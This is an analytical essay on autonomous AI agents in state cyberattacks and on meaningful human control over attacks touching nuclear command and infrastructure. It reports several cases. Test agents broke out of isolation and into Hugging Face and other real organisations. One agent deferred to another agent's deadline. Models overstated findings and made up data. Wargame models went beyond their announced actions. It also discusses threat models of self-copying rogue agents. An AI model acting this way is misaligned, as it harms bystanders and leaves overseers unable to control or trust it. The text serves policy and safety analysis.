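The security company Trend Micro reports that a group compromised six government bodies in Mexico between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, with an AI agent supporting it from the first break-in onwards. In July 2026, hackers used a team of AI agents to attack Taiwan's government for four days. Dream, an Israeli company that recovered the agents' working files, found that the agents had mapped 21 government systems, broken into 85 accounts and taken 2,500 personnel records, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks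 on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that the attackers then targeted Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. It is unclear how far they got, and at the nuclear agency the agents may only have looked for weaknesses.

People disagree about how autonomous the Taiwan operation was. Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, believes it is the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. Taiwan's digital ministry called it a hybrid of manual hacking and AI agents. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*, the security researcher Cris Thomas points out that somebody still had to choose the victim and set the objective. But the agents reportedly also planned later steps of the intrusion, so their operators may have given up some of the approvals the 2025 group kept. Outsiders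 can't easily check, because Dream declined to share its data. Neither Dream nor Taiwan has named the culprit, though messages linked to the operation were in simplified Chinese, which people use mainly in mainland China.

All three operations were espionage, or at least looked like it. One case of disruption may have been an outage at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* links to an AI-powered hack. It is unclear how much of that hack AI carried out, or whether the hackers meant to cause the outage. There is no well-documented case of an AI agent deciding by itself to shut down a power grid or a bank. Mistakes are also harder to correct in an attack than in espionage, because a spy can sort out useless files later, while an agent that switches off the wrong system does harm immediately.

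### Tests on simulated networks

Governments and companies rarely reveal how often real operations fail, so the best data on success rates come from tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, builds simulated networks and records how far a model gets without human help. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete all the steps, which it did in three of ten attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average.

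That network had deliberate weaknesses and nobody defending it. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research and has no planted route for an attacker. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to get through, but in December it reported that two OpenAI models had done so in every run they completed.

| Simulated network | Model | Complete takeovers | Median time and cost |
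|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| The Last Ones, later test | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The models received only an objective. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how they formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median price for GPT-6.2 Astra, a thousand such attempts would cost $168,000, which is very little for a government. The shortage of specialists may therefore soon matter much less.

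Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real target. It had automatic protection software, but no security team or AI to respond to alarms. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. AISI had also accidentally misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they had no passwords. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI as calling this "a position of assumed compromise". The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the models could have broken in from outside.

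AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so a criminal using the public version would probably not get the same results. This hardly matters for military use, since an armed force would not want an agent that refuses to attack. The lack of defenders in the test matters more. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. However, AISI thinks larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' performance.

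AI systems still seem to fail against the hardest targets. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, with challenges in four grades of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, but none of the "elite" ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 per cent in each of the first three grades. None of these tests imitated a nuclear command system. A well-isolated one is presumably closer in difficulty to the elite challenges than to a small company's network, but the ordinary military networks connected to it may not be.

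### Power and water

The most relevant test for electricity and water is AISI's "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, but the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to the industrial equipment, so the test barely measured its ability to attack the equipment itself.

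AISI reports that a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts later in 2026. The simulated network was small and undefended, and the model began with access to it. A real plant may have old or unusual equipment, and causing a particular kind of damage requires knowing how the machinery will respond. The three successes do not establish that an agent could black out a city, but they make it hard to argue that industrial systems are beyond the reach of AI.

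An attacker that has broken into a utility's network in advance, as Volt Typhoon did, would also begin with access. If a government gave an AI agent that access, AISI's generous starting conditions would be fairly realistic, and the main remaining obstacles would be the defenders and the plant's particular machinery.

### False findings

During the 2025 campaign, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it claimed to have found. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

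A spy who receives a false password loses a little time, but false information in an attack could affect what a person approves. Suppose an AI agent reports that a substation supplies only an air base, without having established whether a hospital depends on the same line. An officer may then approve the attack in good faith, so a human will have made the decision, but based on a claim the agent made up.

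Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but the success rates on Zero Energy don't measure this. To finish, a model had to retrieve a particular secret from the network, and AISI could check the answer, so an invented one would have failed. It is harder to check whether an agent has correctly described everything that a foreign power station supplies.

### Agents that went beyond their assignments

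In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models as agents on difficult hacking exercises in an environment that it had meant to isolate from the internet. The agents escaped, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research network, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to the exercises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one agent wrote in its reasoning that the intrusion was "arguably unauthorized" and risky, but the agents continued. Some had found the required answer days earlier but kept going because they wrongly concluded that they would be graded on more than that. The intrusion did not improve their scores.

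Nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as a target, so the case is a real example of what worries Sisson, an intrusion by agents that exceeded their instructions. It is less clear whether it would have broken her rule if the target had been Chinese infrastructure and the purpose had been disruption. People had started the agents and told them to practise hacking, so a government could claim that humans had initiated the operation, even though nobody had wanted it.

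The breach also reduces the doubts about simulated networks, because Hugging Face is a real company with real defenders. They detected and stopped the agents, but only after the agents had reached several internal systems and taken limited data. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the abilities it sees in tests apply in the real world. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous system had attacked it, but not which model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection four days later. Although that was soon enough for two companies on good terms, it would be far too late for two nuclear-armed governments in a crisis.

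Other agents attacked real organisations by mistake. In a test that Irregular ran, a fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. The testers had told OpenAI's model that it had no internet access, but an error had given it access, and it broke into the real site. OpenAI (2026) says the model appears to have mistaken the site for part of the exercise. Big Technology's *Here's Everything OpenAI's Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking* describes a similar incident with a model from Meta.

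After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Paganini (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that three models were involved and that each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards against misuse, but the models still had their safety training. A commander therefore could not assume that two agents with the same orders would react the same way on discovering that a target was civilian.

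Poor instructions explain some of the cases. In late July, AISI found 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the scope of its tests. Two involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved models from another company. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools and had named some systems that were off limits, but it had not explained what else they could use the internet for. The OpenAI model used outside accounts and services to look for a way into the simulated network. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. Clearer limits might have prevented some of this, but they would not have helped in the Hugging Face case, where at least one agent recognised a probable limit and the intrusion went ahead anyway.

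An agent can break into a system while working on a task unrelated to hacking. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching health spending got into non-public files in an Australian government database of health statistics and wrote its own files there. Australia's defence minister called the effect relatively minor, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The delay in discovering and reporting the intrusion was more worrying. OpenAI learned of it in August and informed Australia on 10 September through a public mailbox, and the message took another five days to reach the responsible minister, according to Whiteman, Gold and Saltman in *'Extreme concern' over first known AI hack of a government system*. A hotline between governments would not have helped in June, because nobody yet knew about the intrusion.

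How often agents behave this way is hard to estimate. Three organisations in 141,006 runs is about one per 47,000 runs, but many of those runs may have had no route to the internet, and the figure covers only one company's tests. By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties that its models might have bypassed their security or harmed their services. Monitoring of capable agents is also imperfect. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff let a test continue after a security alert in June.

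Armed forces might do better or worse than the AI companies. They would probably define an agent's targets more carefully than a company running thousands of exercises, and they have more experience controlling dangerous things. But they would send agents into foreign networks on purpose, where the agents would meet systems nobody had described to them. Some precautions that prevented worse accidents in the tests, such as cutting the agent off from the internet, would make an attack impossible.

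### Misleading an agent

An attacking AI agent acts on what it reads in a network, and the defender controls much of what is there. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) suggests that defenders use decoy systems and corrupted data to trap hostile agents or make them less effective. This is still a research proposal, and there seems to be no public case of a defender using these methods against a state's attacking agent.

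People have misled agents. In the 2025 campaign, the operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security companies that were testing their clients' defences. Agents can also mislead each other. OpenAI found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. One agent had hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems when another posted a message telling it to go ahead and giving it a six-minute deadline.

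Deception would help defenders if it led an agent into a decoy, where the agent could do no damage. But it could also make an attack less predictable. For example, if Chinese defenders planted documents that made a military network look unimportant, an American agent might instead attack a civilian port that no American had chosen as a target. A third country could even try to steer an agent toward a target that the agent's owner had forbidden. Sisson worries about this kind of takeover by an intruder.

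### Two programs that did more than their makers wanted

Programmers were losing control of their software long before AI agents existed. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm in November 1988. He had not designed it to destroy anything. The worm could check whether a computer already had a copy, but Morris expected administrators to fake a "yes", so he programmed it to copy itself anyway one in every seven times it got that answer. He badly underestimated how often the worm would return to the same computers, and the copies accumulated until the computers slowed down or stopped working.

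NotPetya, in June 2017, was a deliberate and far more destructive attack. It entered Ukraine through an update to widely used accounting software, then spread to companies worldwide, including the Danish shipper Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. Dubber and Lazar put the combined damage of NotPetya and WannaCry, another self-spreading program of 2017, at more than $14 billion. Russia denies responsibility, so nobody outside its government can say exactly what the attackers intended. But the victims included Russia's own state oil company, Rosneft, which suggests the program spread further than its makers wanted.

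NotPetya might have passed every test in a rule like Sisson's, because humans released it. Neither program could learn or adapt. Every copy did much the same thing, so investigators who understood one could warn everyone else what to expect.

An AI agent is harder to predict than worms such as the Morris worm and NotPetya, because it can change its approach when a defence stops it, and two copies may choose different targets. But an agent could also recognise that it had entered a hospital's network and stop, which neither of those worms could do. The incidents of 2026 suggest that its makers should not count on it to stop.

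### Would a military agent be harder to contain than a drone?

Dubber and Lazar argue that autonomous military cyber agents could cause a catastrophe even if AI never becomes much more intelligent than people. They compare these agents with physical weapons. A drone that escapes its owner's control soon runs out of fuel or ammunition, or breaks down for lack of maintenance, so they liken a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident. A cyber agent doesn't need fuel, ammunition or physical upkeep of its own. If it copied itself to computers in many countries, shutting down one data centre would not stop it, and defenders could never be sure they had found the last copy.

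They expect governments to aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because governments see threats to these services as a way to coerce each other. Smaller countries might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if their leaders are dead or cut off. Competition could push governments to deploy agents before testing them properly. An agent might escape after deployment, or even while still in the laboratory.

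This is a forecast that depends on several assumptions. In 2025 Dubber and Lazar acknowledged that there was no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. AI could already help with each stage of an operation, but they thought it was weakest at deciding what to do at the end, and nobody had reliably joined the stages together. That reservation has been weaker since 2026, when agents carried out long intrusions from start to finish, both in simulations and at Hugging Face.

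The forecast also assumes that an agent could copy itself widely and still work. NotPetya was only a few hundred kilobytes, whereas an advanced AI model is vastly larger and needs powerful computers to run. Dubber and Lazar accept that spreading a model across distant computers would make it slower and harder to coordinate, but they think well-funded states could solve this engineering problem within a few years. They add that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large organisations without being detected in time, so a model's size would not necessarily lead to its discovery. But moving a large file once is much easier than secretly running a large model for months on other people's machines.

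The Hugging Face incident does not settle whether people could stop such an agent. The agents worked together, shared what they had learned and were persistent. But they ran inside OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI could end those tests and lock away the model that had driven most of the intrusion. They depended on the company's computers much as a drone depends on fuel. A military agent that depended on its government's data centres would have the same weakness, and the government could stop it as long as it knew what the agent was doing. An agent that carried its own model would not have this weakness, so its makers could not switch it off.

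Another objection is that agents are too brittle to survive without supervision, particularly against an enemy who feeds them false information. Dubber and Lazar reply that software can interpret computer networks more easily than a battlefield, because data travels in standard formats, and that even very simple programs did enormous damage in 2017. The reply is convincing about agents' capacity to do harm but less so about their capacity to pursue a purpose for months, since a program that acts at random can be very destructive without being able to evade a determined search.

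Dubber and Lazar doubt governments could enforce a ban, and would rather make infrastructure easier to run without computers. They want water and energy companies to separate their networks and keep manual controls and paper copies of critical records, so staff could keep services going while they removed an intruder. These measures would limit the damage from an escaped agent, but would work equally well against an attack that a president had personally approved.

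## What does a human decision add, and when is it only a formality?

People who want only humans to start cyberattacks on nuclear command systems and critical infrastructure have to explain what a human decision adds. They usually argue that people have better judgement in a crisis, that somebody must answer for the harm, and that a rival can make sense of an attack only if a person meant it. All three arguments assume that the person actually makes the decision. An officer who approves whatever appears on a screen adds very little, although the attack would still satisfy a rule that humans must initiate it.

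### People who departed from doctrine

In Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, the defence scholar Michael O'Hanlon bases his case for human judgement on three Cold War crises. In each, someone showed more restraint than the doctrine of the day recommended.

In 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was shipping nuclear-capable missiles to Cuba. Almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes against the Soviet positions. They did not know how many nuclear weapons had already arrived, and Soviet submarines nearby carried nuclear torpedoes. Kennedy instead ordered the navy to block further weapons shipments to the island, and negotiated quietly with Moscow. He offered to remove American missiles from Turkey and never to invade Cuba, and the Soviets took their missiles home.

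In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that would land within perhaps 20 minutes. Its sensors had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real American attack would be much larger, since five missiles would provoke retaliation without doing much damage to Soviet nuclear forces. *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* (Getto, 2026) points out that Petrov also knew the system was new and untested.

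Two months later, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which its forces loaded dummy nuclear warheads onto aircraft. Soviet intelligence could not tell that the warheads were fake, and Soviet forces prepared real ones. When American intelligence noticed the preparations, the Air Force general Leonard Perroots realised what was happening and advised his superiors not to respond in kind. Historians still disagree about how close this came to starting a war.

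O'Hanlon thinks an AI trained on the doctrines of the time might have recommended the air strikes, a "retaliation" against an attack that never happened, or a nuclear alert. Kennedy, Petrov and Perroots all used knowledge that did not come from sensors. Kennedy had fought in a war and watched his own government bungle an invasion of Cuba the year before. Petrov asked what the Americans could hope to gain, and Perroots worked out why the Soviets were afraid. Officials could bring similar knowledge to a cyberattack. For example, an AI agent might correctly report that a Chinese military satellite link is poorly defended, but an official might know that Chinese leaders expect an American strike this week and would take a failure of the link as its beginning.

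One objection is that O'Hanlon chose crises that ended well. If Petrov had believed his screen, the case would now be an argument against relying on people. The advisers who wanted to bomb Cuba were people too. And an AI model built today would not be limited to the doctrine of 1962, because its training data includes a great deal about all three crises and how they ended. O'Hanlon accepts much of this. He says it would be imprudent to assume that people will always show restraint, and that a very good AI might do better than some of them.

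None of these decisions was about a cyberattack. The two from 1983 concerned nuclear launches and alerts, but Kennedy was deciding whether to attack another country's nuclear weapons with conventional bombs. A cyberattack on a nuclear command system resembles those air strikes, because its planners may think of it as limited while the victim fears that nuclear weapons will follow. O'Hanlon concludes that a ban on AI starting a nuclear war should also cover conventional strikes on nuclear weapons.

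However, Kennedy and Petrov knew they might be starting a nuclear war, while an officer who approves an attack on a communications network may not feel that anything so serious is at stake. Many players in the wargame with 580 participants thought such an attack was less likely to escalate than an air strike. People's caution about nuclear weapons therefore does not automatically extend to cyberattacks on the systems that control them, so somebody has to tell the officer what the network is for.

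### AI models in simulated crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, also tested how AI models behave in such crises by having three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear-armed superpowers. The models played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, over 329 turns in total. On each turn, each side predicted the other's next move, announced what it would do, and then secretly chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

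In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached or passed each step.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

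The last column makes GPT-5.2 look more reckless than it was. To imitate the confusion of war, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, it had chosen a less extreme, though still very severe, action, and the game had replaced it with all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. But if deadlines do have this effect, a military that tested an agent only in calm conditions could badly misjudge how it would act in a crisis.

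The models also never chose any of the eight options that involved concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender, even when they were losing. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of their choices. Kennedy, by contrast, got out of the Cuban crisis partly by making concessions.

These results do not show that people would have done better, because Payne's games had no human players. The games also had winners and losers, which may have encouraged the models to value territory more than a real leader would. Payne suggests that the human record may be misleading too, since no crisis between great powers has yet put enough pressure on leaders to make them use nuclear weapons. The companies have since released much more capable models. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all the games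 were in English. Other researchers have found that a model's values can vary with the language of the question, so a Chinese commander consulting the same model in Chinese might get different advice.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with AI models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Both had to recommend a response to the president and set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario affected them significantly. In another 2024 experiment, Rivera and colleagues had five models run countries that could trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, although peaceful actions were more common than violent ones.

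*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which reviews this work, also describes simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. It warns that no method yet exists to verify that an advanced model will not escalate a conflict catastrophically.

The experiments are a good reason not to let a model decide on a strategic attack by itself, but they are weaker evidence that people decide well. They also raise a problem for human decisions that rely on AI advice. If a model that never makes concessions draws up the president's options, the president may choose freely among them and still never see a concession like the one Kennedy made.

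### Somebody to answer for the attack

A human decision adds a person whom a government can punish, even if that person's judgement were no better than a machine's. In Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a retired nuclear war planner argues that a named human must remain accountable for the most dangerous uses of AI, including autonomous cyber campaigns, and that a model's recommendation is no substitute for a chain of command. HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank, argues that human control already has an implicit basis in international law because the law requires accountability.

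The state is legally responsible in any case, but the threat of punishment works better on officials because they can be imprisoned or dismissed. That threat may also help prevent harm, since an official whose name will be on the order has a personal reason to ask whether a substation supplies a hospital before approving an attack on it.

Naming the person would also help a government acknowledge or deny an attack. Suppose only one office in Washington could approve attacks on Chinese infrastructure, and it recorded every approval. If Beijing complained about a blackout, American officials could find out within minutes whether anyone had ordered it. Beijing might not believe their answer, but the officials would know the truth and could try to stop the agent. Without such a record, honest officials might need days to find out, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

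Human control has not prevented serious cyberattacks, since people ordered the most damaging ones so far. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, but Russia has not handed them over. Officials have little reason to fear punishment for attacks their own government wanted. Accountability mainly restrains people who exceed their orders, and only if their government is willing to punish them.

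A government can also hold somebody responsible without requiring that person to approve each attack. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expects armed forces to write rules that assign responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems, as they already do when ships run aground (Kahn, 2025, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*). They probably will, but it is fair to blame a captain for running aground because the captain could have steered elsewhere. If an officer had a few seconds to approve an AI agent's request and no means of checking it, punishing the officer would assign blame without having prevented anything. The need to hold somebody responsible is therefore a stronger reason to require human approval when the officer has a real chance to decide.

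### Attacks that a rival is supposed to understand

Some cyberattacks are meant to send a message. Suppose China is blockading Taiwan and the United States stops the cranes at a Chinese port for an hour as a warning. For the warning to work, Beijing has to recognise that the Americans meant to stop the cranes, meant to keep the stoppage short, and could do worse. If an AI agent chose the port and the hour, Beijing might read meaning into details that no American had considered, such as the port also serving nuclear submarines. If Beijing believed that American agents often acted on their own, it might not take the stoppage as a warning.

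Payne's games suggest that AI models could be poor at conveying a government's intentions. When little was at stake, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. At the middle level of escalation it went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of cases, and at the highest level in 60 per cent. Its rivals did not learn to predict this. If a government told such an agent to give a measured warning, the agent might do something much more threatening.

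The accidents added to the confusion, because only the side that had one knew it was an accident. At least one occurred in 86 per cent of the games. In several games, Claude's output described its own accident as possible cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. This makes Sisson's worry about accidents more serious, because the side responsible may benefit from the confusion.

But most cyberattacks are not meant as signals. The makers of Stuxnet wanted the Iranians to blame faulty machinery, and a group that maintains hidden access to a power grid does not want anyone to notice. The signalling argument for a human decision seems weaker for operations like these, but it still has some force because secrecy often fails and the victim then has to interpret what it has found. Someone should consider beforehand how the operation would look to the other side if it were discovered.

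Human control can also make a threat less convincing. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, published in 2025, which suggest that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because people have less control. Automation removes the chance that a leader will lose courage at the last moment. But to coerce a rival, a government must also convince it that giving in will stop the attack. A system that nobody can hold back may also be impossible to call off, and then the rival gains nothing by complying.

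Signalling is thus a good reason for human control over open attacks in a crisis, but not over the secret operations that make up most state cyber activity in peacetime. The case for human control over secret operations depends mainly on judgement and responsibility.

### Two hundred requests an hour

Suppose an officer supervises several AI agents in an enemy's networks, and the agents together send 200 requests an hour for permission to act. The officer has 18 seconds for each request, which is enough to read the target's name and a one-line summary, but not to find out who else depends on the target. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the officer can check six requests an hour, or 3 per cent of them, and checking them all would take 34 officers.

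Suppose one request in 400 would cut off a hospital. The officer would see about four of them among the 1,600 requests in an eight-hour shift. Approving everything would be the right decision 99.75 per cent of the time, and on most days the officer would get no sign of the exceptions. After a few weeks, almost anyone would approve requests out of habit.

Getto describes something similar in real wars. Operators who have to approve a thousand targets in a day are "rubber-stamping", he writes. In an eight-hour day, they would have less than 29 seconds for each. Human rights investigators questioned whether meaningful review was possible at the speed of Israel's AI-assisted targeting in Gaza. Getto also points out that Petrov had only one alarm to consider and time to doubt it. With dozens of alerts on his screen, each marked as highly reliable, he might have decided differently.

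More time would not entirely solve the problem, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias. Kahn warns that this can happen even when other evidence contradicts the machine, and that a human in the loop can give "a false sense of security". She and Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, tested for this bias by asking members of the public in nine countries to identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. If officers are similar, a short introductory course could make them worse at supervising an agent than no course.

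Adding a person can even make things worse. Kahn gives the example of the F/A-18, a US Navy fighter. When a catapult launches it from an aircraft carrier, the pilot must keep their hands off the control stick, because the computer sets the correct angle more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot watches and remains responsible. This is a convincing case for leaving fast technical tasks to machines, since everyone agrees on what a launch should achieve and engineers can test the computer thousands of times. Deciding whether to black out a city during a crisis is different because people may disagree about what the attack should achieve, and nobody can test the decision on the actual city beforehand.

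The officer who gets 200 requests an hour would probably have more control with fewer decisions to make. The officer could spend an afternoon with engineers and intelligence analysts on one decision, such as disabling one port company's cranes for six hours tonight and touching nothing else. The agent could then take hundreds of technical steps without asking for approval. The Chinese operators who used Claude in 2025 worked somewhat like this, though they spent only minutes on each decision.

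### Symbolic oversight

Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar who responded to Sisson, makes much the same criticism of military systems in general. In many systems that officially have a human in or on the loop, he writes, the human's role amounts to "formal approval or symbolic oversight", with little opportunity to intervene. He thinks governments should have to show that human control is genuine. In his view, nuclear command and the choice of lethal targets need a person in or on the loop, but some surveillance and supply systems could gradually do without one, provided that people can later trace what the machine did.

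Cyberattacks are hard to place in Sun's division. Mapping a foreign network is surveillance, and may be harmless by itself. But if the network belongs to a nuclear command system, mapping it can frighten its owner as much as an attack would. A rule that sorted operations only by type would let an agent do this mapping alone, so the rule needs to depend on the target as well.

Demonstrating control would be easier if governments agreed on what it is. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway?* traces the term "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the British organisation Article 36. People who use the term still disagree about how much control is enough, but they broadly agree that a person who simply approves what an AI suggests is not exercising meaningful control, at least when lives are at stake. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled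 warfare* draws this point from the word "meaningful". Lin prefers the phrase to plain "human control" because it draws attention to what the human is supposed to do.

Jiang wants Washington and Beijing to define the term together, and the differences between governments suggest he is right. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found that countries understand human control differently. One may take it to mean a person in the loop and another a person on the loop. In China, NC3 refers mainly to the software and applications of command systems, whereas the American definition also includes the infrastructure for detecting attacks, planning and directing forces. The two governments could therefore sign a ban on autonomous attacks against NC3 and still disagree about whether it protected a radar station.

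Russia endorses the principle of human judgement but resists the details. It told this year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. But it has objected to terms such as "explainability" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them, according to Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The objection is fair, but it also suits a government that does not want others to examine how its officials decide.

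*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists awareness, knowledge of how to use the weapon, control over the context, predictability and accountability as parts of meaningful human control. It argues that an operator who understands both the weapon and its surroundings can better predict what the weapon will do. This suits a missile over the sea, where the surroundings are simple. In a cyberattack, the surroundings are somebody else's network, and the attacker knows only the part it has seen.

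### What real authority would require

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command*, published in the US journal Arms Control Today in November 2026, argues that agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into working safeguards. The same is true of cyberattacks. To have real authority over an attack, a person would need to know what the target is connected to, have time to think, and be able to refuse the attack, limit what the AI agent does after approval, and stop it.

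Knowledge is the hardest of these to supply. The person approving an attack has to know whether the target also serves nuclear forces, hospitals or homes, and will often depend on AI for the answer. NTI (2025), a US nuclear security organisation, reports its advisers' concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but not enough, because AI and other new technologies can make the information people rely on less trustworthy. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes that, at a minimum, leaders making nuclear decisions must know when an AI produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and level of confidence, and keep the authority to decide.

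For a cyberattack, this would mean showing the officer which links the agent has confirmed, which it has only inferred, and which parts of the network nobody has examined. Getto wants AI systems to explain every recommendation in terms a commander can understand before anyone acts on it. But he also says these models cannot explain their reasoning even to their developers, so a clear explanation may be false. Having a separate team check the most important links against other sources would be more reliable. If the team cannot establish whether a satellite link carries nuclear orders, the officer should assume it does.

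Planning needs the same care as the final decision. When people plan an attack on conventional forces, military staff can check whether it might threaten the enemy's nuclear forces. In the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang fear that nobody will do this if both the planning software and the weapon are partly autonomous. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, writes in its *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that the speed of AI may endanger human oversight of both a decision and the plans behind it.

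Time to decide should be easier to provide, at least for the side that starts an attack, because it chooses when to act. A government that has had hidden access to a power company for three years can spare a day to decide whether to use it. A defender who has to respond at once does not have that time, and much of the argument for letting machines decide concerns such defenders.

An officer's power to refuse depends partly on procedure. If an attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, a tired or distracted officer can approve it by doing nothing. Kahl's proposal for encounters between American and Chinese forces avoids this by requiring "affirmative" authorisation, and a rule on cyberattacks could do the same. Officers also need to know that refusing will not end their careers. A government could test whether officers do refuse by including flawed requests in exercises, such as one that would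 cut off a fictional hospital, and counting how many they reject. If they reject almost none, their approval is a formality.

The Townhall column recommends dual control where the harm would be irreversible, so that no one can approve an attack alone. Nuclear forces have long used this safeguard against a rogue or mistaken officer, but it would do less to catch a machine's error, because two officers who read the same false summary will probably make the same mistake. The second officer should therefore have a different source of information or the task of finding reasons to say no.

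Approval also has to limit what the agent may do next. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and a simulated accident turned them into all-out war. An officer's intentions limit an attack only if something in the agent or the network enforces them. The order should name the target, the effect and the period, and the agent should have to stop and ask if the target differs from its description. The Hugging Face incident suggests that a written instruction would not be enough to enforce these limits.

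One stronger safeguard would be to separate the agent that explores a foreign network from the software that can damage it. Klare and Liang want nuclear-armed states to put a similar gap between the systems that warn of an attack and those that authorise a launch, so that a person has to carry the information from one to the other. Separated from the damaging software, the exploring agent could do little deliberate harm, even if it badly misunderstood its orders. But it could still break something by accident, and its presence in a nuclear command system would be just as alarming.

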